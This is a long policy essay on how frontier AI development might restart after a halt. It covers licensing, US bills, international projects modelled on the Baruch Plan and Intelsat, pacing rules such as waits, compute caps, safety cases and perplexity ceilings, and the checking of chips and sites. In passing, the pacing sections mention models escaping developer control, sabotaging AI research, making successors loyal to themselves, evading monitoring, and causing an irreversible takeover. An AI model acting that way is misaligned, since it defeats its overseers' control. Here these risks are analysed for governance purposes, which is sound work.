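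The power to withdraw a licence matters as much as the conditions for getting one. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, and the commission did not need a court's approval first. The reactors restarted in 1989, after the owner had changed its management and retrained its staff. An AI regulator would need to act just as quickly and hold the hearing afterwards. But a suspended AI company would still have its weights, chips and staff, so the licence should specify who takes custody of the weights.

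### US proposals stop short of licensing developers

California's SB 53, a disclosure law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they try to prevent public safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These requirements don't give the state the power to approve or block a training run before it begins.

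The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced on 23 July 2026. Independent verifiers would continually assess the largest developers, according to the summary on BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would license the verifiers but not the developers. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, points out that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unsound.

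In June, Anthropic published its own framework, which called for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

The confidential draft bill that Politico published on 16 October was narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under it the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other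 agency or official could suspend a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | A licence for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company | Verifiers licensed by the government | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | The regulator, or verifiers it licenses |
| Who can stop the work | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The regulator |
| Grounds for stopping it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk above a fixed level of harm, from three causes | Breach of any licence condition |
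| While the decision is pending | Work continues | Work continues | New work waits |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that under the draft bill the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model unblocked. Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or define a safe model. Hashim does say the draft has good provisions on company security and containment failures.

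Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, because a court would make it harder for the government to abuse orders like that summer's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a licensing law could protect companies by letting them appeal quickly after the decision, with dangerous work stopped in the meantime. The draft would also have been little use against the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei describes the damage as minimal, so Commerce would have had to convince a judge that much greater harm was imminent.

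Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause overriding state laws. Amodei then went well beyond the leaked text in his essay of 30 November. He wrote that the government should be able to block internal training as well as releases, through a defined administrative process, and that either government agencies or evaluators they license should test models. He also wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). However, companies can accept these principles and still fight over the wording of a bill.

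Congress has passed none of this. The FRONTIER Act went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill grew out of a wider package, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that package the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall as written, because it would override so many state laws. The White House has preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

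### What an international project would look like

The strictest design for a joint project is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would work on safety in highly secure facilities, and its members would fund it jointly and share the benefits equitably. Companies could still build narrow systems. The proposal sets aside how states would agree on the moratorium or write it into law, which are the hardest parts.

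Most plans for a "CERN for AI" would give public researchers enough chips to do work that only companies can do now, and would leave the companies free to continue. Such a laboratory would add to the existing competition, so it would serve as a partial restart only if states also kept the companies' advanced work stopped. Twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory meant as a partial restart would have to drop that openness, at least for model weights and training methods.

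Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, prefer Intelsat as a model. The United States and its partners set it up in 1964 to build a single satellite network for international telephone and television. Each country's votes and profits depended on how much it had invested. The American member held about 61% of the votes at first, but important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. The network covered the globe by 1969, and more than 100 countries eventually joined Intelsat.

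Forethought's version for AI would begin with the United States, its closest intelligence partners and the countries that supply essential chip-making equipment. The United States would keep a narrow majority of the votes, members would forbid the largest training runs outside the project, and several countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights so that none could use them alone. Other states could join later and share the returns. The United States would be more likely to accept this plan than MAGIC, because it would share control without giving it up. For the same reason, the plan offers China little, since a country that joined later would have to stop its own most advanced work in exchange for a minority vote.

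The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A" through a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms-control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier development, so that each can take its time without fearing that the other is cutting corners. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls this joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. Plan A is therefore closer to international licensing than to one shared laboratory.

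Letting supervised work continue would also reduce the reward for cheating. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little if legal projects with many more chips kept advancing, but it could overtake everyone else if all legal work had stopped. However, the legal projects would keep training skilled staff and maintaining equipment that either government could seize if the deal collapsed.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate the terms on which work could resume. If China proved determined to race, the United States would restart development anyway, as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. Amodei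 accepts that the United States should seek some coordination with China but puts more weight on slowing development at home and restricting chip exports.

### What states refused to give up in 1946

States have already considered combining a joint international project with licensing to control a dangerous technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier and presidential adviser, presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, such as mining uranium and producing plutonium. It would license and inspect harmless uses in individual countries, and do its own research so that it always knew more than anyone trying to cheat.

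The two sides disagreed about who should give something up first. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later, which would have ended the American advantage before anyone could check what Stalin was building. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, which the Soviet Union would not accept.

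In December the UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

A joint AI project would raise the same problem of who must concede first. The United States leads, so China would have to accept inspection and a halt while it was behind. American officials would have to give up their country's lead based on untested inspections. MAGIC requires roughly what Baruch did, while Forethought's plan avoids the problem by initially excluding the main rival. Lifland's proposal would have the leading country make the first sacrifice, which the United States did not do in 1946. It kept making bombs during the talks and exploded two at Bikini Atoll that July.

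I would be wrong to treat one failure as proof that such a project is impossible.

Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme the previous August, so perhaps no draft could have succeeded. Rivals have since cooperated on expensive technology. The United States, China, Russia and the European Union are all partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, but none of them had to stop its own fusion research to join.

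### One site or several?

A single international project would have no permitted rivals during the halt, so it could spend an extra six months on tests without losing customers. Licensed companies would still compete with each other, and each would be tempted to do only the minimum its licence required. A single project would also give inspectors fewer places to watch.

Running more sites could make a serious accident much more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five licensed laboratories has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident in ten years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. For a single laboratory with the same yearly risk, it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The single site would remain safer unless its yearly risk rose to nearly 10%.

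A single international project could rush its work even without a competitor. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, largely because they feared that Germany would get there first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb within reach, yet the work continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. An AI project would be under pressure to justify its budget and deliver results to governments, and its leaders might believe rumours of a secret rival. The project's members could guard against rushing by letting a separate body, with its own staff and money, decide when each stage of work may begin.

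Theft from a single project would also do more damage, since everything worth stealing would be in one place. The Manhattan Project kept its bomb designers at a guarded site in New Mexico, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Supporters of a single project can fairly reply that five companies have more staff to bribe and more networks to break into, and that a state-backed project could afford better security than any of them. But an international project would have to admit staff from countries that spy on one another.

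The most serious objection is concentrated power. If one institution has the only advanced AI, whoever controls it may be able to dominate everyone else, and no competitor could resist. Giving one country a majority of the votes is a weak safeguard, because whoever controls that country's government would control the project. Licensing several companies leaves more than one centre of power, but they would all depend on the regulator's goodwill, and a government could punish a company for criticising it by suspending its licence.

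As a partial safeguard, the American report behind the Baruch Plan proposed spreading dangerous nuclear plants among different countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would still have their own. An AI project could spread its data centres in the same way and require keys from several countries to run the model weights. Important decisions could need a supermajority, as they did at Intelsat. But each extra site makes inspection and security harder, so protecting the project against a takeover in this way would lose part of the advantage of having a single project. On balance, a few licensed developers under a strong regulator look less dangerous than a project controlled by one government. A project with genuinely shared control might be better than either, but nobody has shown that rival states would accept one.

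### How exclusion changes the lobbying

Before a restart, most AI companies want the halt to end. Once a government licenses some of them, those companies have a reason to support strict rules for newcomers and lenient ones for themselves, while the rest will either lobby for a licence or attack the system as a cartel. A single international project would shut out every company, including the richest, so they could all lobby together.

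The United States led the international satellite project Intelsat, but it also opened it to competition after a near-monopoly of about two decades, which was long enough to build the network. American companies began asking in 1983 for permission to run their own international satellites, and in 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the national interest. One of the newcomers, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988 and campaigned for years against Intelsat's remaining privileges. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and bought PanAmSat five years later.

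A joint AI project that left out a capable ally could lead that ally to start its own. British scientists helped to build the atomic bomb, but an American law of August 1946 cut Britain off from further work. Within months, the British government decided to make its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

Governments could reduce the resentment by granting a licence to any developer that meets published conditions, instead of fixing the number of licences. A joint project could offer companies shares in return for their models and staff, and sell its services to outsiders on equal terms. These measures would help with companies that mainly want income, but would do little for a government that wants to control the technology or fears what its neighbour will do with it.

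### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but neither has publicly agreed to limit AI development. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

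Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

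After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That limits how armies use AI but not what AI either country can train. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

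A government that holds this view is unlikely to put its best models into a joint project. Shared testing methods are a more plausible start, because both countries could use them to license their own companies without handing over model weights. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

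## Could development restart at a limited speed?

After a government decides who may resume advanced work, it can still limit how fast they go. It could make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one, cap the computing power they spend on research, require a safety argument before each step, or limit how capable models may be and raise that limit in stages. Most of these proposals date from the second half of 2026 and were designed for companies that were still working at full speed. They would also work as terms for a restart, because each allows development to continue at a limited speed.

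### A wait before a new model helps build the next

AI companies use their models to build better models, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers much of this harmless. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei notes that models have for years helped Anthropic filter data and speed up the arithmetic on its chips. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human taking part or understanding the result, and the successor could do the same. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to do this and that no company should let them.

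His proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger frontier model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's experimental wait is shorter, at 14 days, and applies to each model that advances the frontier, according to Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

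The wait restricts one kind of internal use but not training, sales or safety research, so customers could have a new model before the company's own researchers do. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts this as an advantage because the public would learn what a model can do before it speeds up anything else. The wait also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself.

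Häggström found Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, and six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

A wait may also slow research less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 30 days, and each one lets it do research 10% faster than the last. Under a 60-day wait, its researchers are always two models behind, so they work at 1/1.1², or 83%, of the speed they would reach without the wait. Under a 14-day wait, they are one model behind for about half of each month and lose about 4% of that speed.

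Longer waits slow research much more. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month wait, which would leave the same researchers nine models behind and working at 42% of full speed, at least until slower research spaced the models further apart. Another option is a freeze, which bars every model above a fixed level of ability from AI research for as long as the rule lasts. The gap between the models a company has and the ones its researchers may use then keeps growing.

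The word "significantly" in Amodei's proposal could create a loophole. A company that improved its model a little every week might never produce one significantly stronger than the last, and so might never have to wait.

### A cap on the computing power spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The cap covers training runs, experiments with new algorithms, the production of training data, and any internal use of models that supports these. In the paper's example, the share spent on this research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could therefore sell more while its research slowed, which might make a cap easier to accept than a halt.

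If the company keeps buying chips, though, a cap on the share used for research soon loosens. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 chips had been using 64,000 of them for research, and a 15% cap cuts that to 15,000. If its total doubles every year, the cap will allow 60,000 research chips after two years, almost as many as the laboratory used before. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, offers a firmer version, in which spending on AI research would be fixed at 10% of the company's total computing spend at the end of 2026, or at zero. Better algorithms would weaken even a fixed limit over time, but buying more chips would not raise it.

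The AI Futures Project had earlier proposed a similar limit, set through minimum shares for permitted work. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, the group would make companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety research share to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, and would then learn less about their real systems from the safety work. The group would start with a safety research minimum of about 5% and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

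If the minimum share for customers were 100%, this rule would amount to a pause on training. A government could then allow a partial restart by lowering the figure in steps. A company could evade the rule by asking an outside firm to run its model on training tasks, counting this as serving a customer, and buying back the results. To prevent this, the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

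Computing power for safety work could come from customers instead of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. When the laboratory took extra chips for safety from its customers, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more hopeful starting assumption. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. This result challenges proposals to give customers more computing power. But the regulator in Gan's model must allow every new capability by a deadline, which rules out the long slowdowns that the AI Futures Project has in mind. The figures also depend on how much the model assumes a given amount of computing power improves safety.

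### How much time would these limits buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays with its own model of how AI speeds up AI research. The first of the model's two main milestones is full automation of AI research, when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives median delays for the waits and for Anthropic's postponed pretraining, and Larsen and Dean give a rougher estimate for a cap.

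| Limit | Conditions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Stays in force throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Happens once, while research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous abilities |
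| 15% cap on research computing | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster |

Gould and Bostock, who are outside the group, ran its model for superintelligence and got delays of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Because they used the same model, their figures confirm the calculation but do not independently support its assumptions. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would provide less than half a year.

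The estimate for the pretraining delay looks surprisingly small, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Still, a small effect makes sense because researchers keep finding better methods while a run is postponed, and the run benefits from them when it starts. If algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then six weeks of research makes the same chips about 14% more effective (3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14). The company can also use its chips for other work in the meantime. A cap on research slows progress more because it slows the work that would otherwise make up for the delay.

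The numbers depend heavily on a model that has recently been wrong. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their original method had huge weaknesses. It predicted when coding would be fully automated by extrapolating the length of the tasks AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough, or whether any length would. In August they preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

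Less than three months later, METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of the August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group now expects full automation of AI research in 2027 and has not settled on an explanation for its mistake. If it is right about 2027, a rule that begins in January has only months to work before the first milestone, which may partly explain why the estimated delays are short.

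The estimates could also be too high. A wait delays progress most when new models greatly speed up research, so anyone who doubts that they do should expect an even shorter delay, and should also worry less about needing one. The order of the estimates is more reliable than their size, because a rule that slows most research will delay progress more than one that postpones a single training run, however fast the field is moving.

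Extra time is probably worth more later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research. The AI Futures Project expects a constant cap to add most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak, and a wait to slow progress more at higher levels of ability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, with the cap slowing progress immediately and the wait taking over as models improve.

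### Permission for each step

Waits and caps apply the same limit to safe and dangerous work. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, could let the limit vary with the risk. In the version Westover describes, a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must stop development until it has answered them. OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation before further RL runs would apply a similar idea during training.

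Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, makes two main objections to a rule that examines models one at a time. The first is that deployment is only part of the danger. Someone could steal a company's algorithms before it has built any dangerous model, and the rule would miss that risk. The second is that the rule may slow development too late, since a company would go at full speed until the auditors saw a serious problem. Rivals would have trouble believing a promise to stop at that point, and governments would have little time left to negotiate.

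The other objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and they might approve work that should have stopped or favour some companies over others. Westover adds that the rule could discourage companies from running the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour, and that it could also delay work long enough for an adversary to catch up.

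The same group viewed the idea more favorably in August, when it called a limit on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal rule, provided governments had time to prepare. Unlike a cap on chips, such a limit would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. The group's example was a ceiling of about 1% a month on each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The group called the 1% threshold enormously high and compared it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. It proposed the figure only because it thought a full-speed race would carry a 75% risk.

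These objections are persuasive against relying on safety cases alone to slow companies that are already racing. They are weaker in a restart, where doubtful work stays stopped while the auditors decide, as it would under a licence, so the rule can't take effect too late. The auditors would still face pressure to approve projects, and that pressure would probably grow as expensive chips sat unused. A government could limit the harm from a bad decision by also capping research computing, so that even a project the auditors should have rejected could not move very fast.

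### A ceiling on ability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure. Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for that measure and published the company's own figures, despite what they would reveal to competitors.

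Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the recorded probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), then

perplexity = exp[ −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* ].

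The quantity inside the square brackets is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, limiting a model's ability means setting a minimum perplexity.

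*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. Developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

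Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as pretraining algorithms improved, because when a company finds a better pretraining method, its models' perplexity falls even if it uses no more computation. But companies could reach successive limits quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the limits were 0.02 apart, OpenAI would have taken 11 months to get from one to the next at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI accepts that it tested on only a small amount of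 text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it ignores RL. A summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of ability (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

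Kaplan also objects that companies can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. The remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more RL, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. He would track general ability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, quantified the first objection using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. By these figures, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75% of the original. In practice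 the limit might slow progress less, because these companies were free to improve their pretraining. Under a limit they would put that money into RL instead, as Kaplan expects.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a single-token word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another company splits the same word into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although both models predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Testers can correct for this by averaging over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model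 that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

Perplexity would be useful in combination with other measurements, as OpenAI proposes. Companies would still need to agree on the limits, and Amodei warned in September that some coordination of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.

### Slow down, or stop first?

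Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want slower progress. Amodei rejects a pause and wants limits on development as it continues, while the AI Futures Project would stop development first and resume it slowly only if talks with China failed.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he expects another year or two of work on them to make a large difference. A country could perhaps maintain a slowdown of that length through domestic rules, but not one lasting the many years Lifland expects the work to take.

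The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. That would give the United States time to pause and negotiate. Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack argues that this advantage will increasingly speed up American progress as AI does more of the research, so the United States could make up lost ground if talks failed. This weakens the claim that slowing down would hand the lead to China, although more computing power would not stop China from stealing the results.

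Both positions have weaknesses. The waiting period alone would provide much less time than Amodei wants, so he has to rely on other measures, such as blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Blocking models this way again raises Westover's problem of who can judge when the safeguards are good enough. The AI Futures Project is asking for an immediate pause based on forecasts that changed sharply within three months. In August its own members disagreed about whether to slow development aggressively right away. But its August forecast was wrong because it expected too little acceleration, and that error is a poor reason to wait.

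## How could anyone check that restarted work stays within its limits?

Waits, caps and ceilings work only if someone can tell when a company has broken them. This is easiest when a government has ordered all large AI sites to switch off, because any large run is then a breach, whatever the chips are computing. An inspector can check for one with an electricity meter. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws at least 70 megawatts at full load, and there is no innocent explanation for a site using that much power when it should be off.

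After a partial restart, a site can legally use power to answer customers' questions, but it could use the same power to train a new model, which isn't allowed. The inspector therefore has to find out what the chips are computing. The company will want to keep much of that secret because it includes customers' messages and the model's weights.

Some partial restarts are harder to check than others. If only inference is allowed, the inspector needs to know whether a site is training anything. If training is allowed up to a limit, someone has to add up the computation over weeks, perhaps across several sites. A rule that allows only narrow systems is even harder to check, because training a protein model involves much the same arithmetic as training a chatbot. The inspector would have to read the code and the data to tell them apart.

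### Finding the chips

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with a register. Within 120 days, each country would have to list every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it into a site declared to the treaty's technical body. The country would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. Anyone could keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s in an unmonitored building. A larger cluster spread over several buildings would still exceed the limit, because chips also count as one cluster if fast links connect them or they work together on the same job.

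Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and power supply, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Each government would have to search its own territory for small clusters, using sales records, interviews and police searches.

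Some of the technology for tracking chips already exists. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place, which shows the farthest the chip could be from that server. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that such checks are feasible if physical inspections back them up, but have significant shortcomings.

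No American law requires these checks yet. In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that might go into the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could meet them.

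Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a House committee's version gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept "periodic" audits. Owners could move chips before an audit they expected, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The committee's text also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would be of little use for policing a halt at American laboratories. Even a perfect register of chip locations wouldn't show what the chips are being used for.

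### Inspectors on the site

The draft agreement would require continuous checks at each declared site. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and re-run some of the operator's declared jobs. They could also insist on slow connections between chips. Training on many chips moves far more data between them than inference does, so slow connections would let a site serve customers but make a large training run impractical. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

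For the mid-sized training runs that the draft allows, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for a copy of the model at any stage and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. These checks are much more intrusive than measuring power, but they are the only part of the draft that would let inspectors distinguish a medical model from a general one.

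Stationing inspectors on site is an established way to check compliance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and test uranium, but an inspector can learn almost nothing about what chips are computing by standing next to them. Inspectors at an AI site would therefore mainly protect the measuring equipment and make sure that nobody rewired the building.

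The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. A country would have to open a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) warn that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

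An independent inspectorate would also be unusual between two rivals. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms-control agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. The draft allows for this by giving the United States and China all the information the technical body collects, so each can reach its own conclusion.

### Telling training from inference

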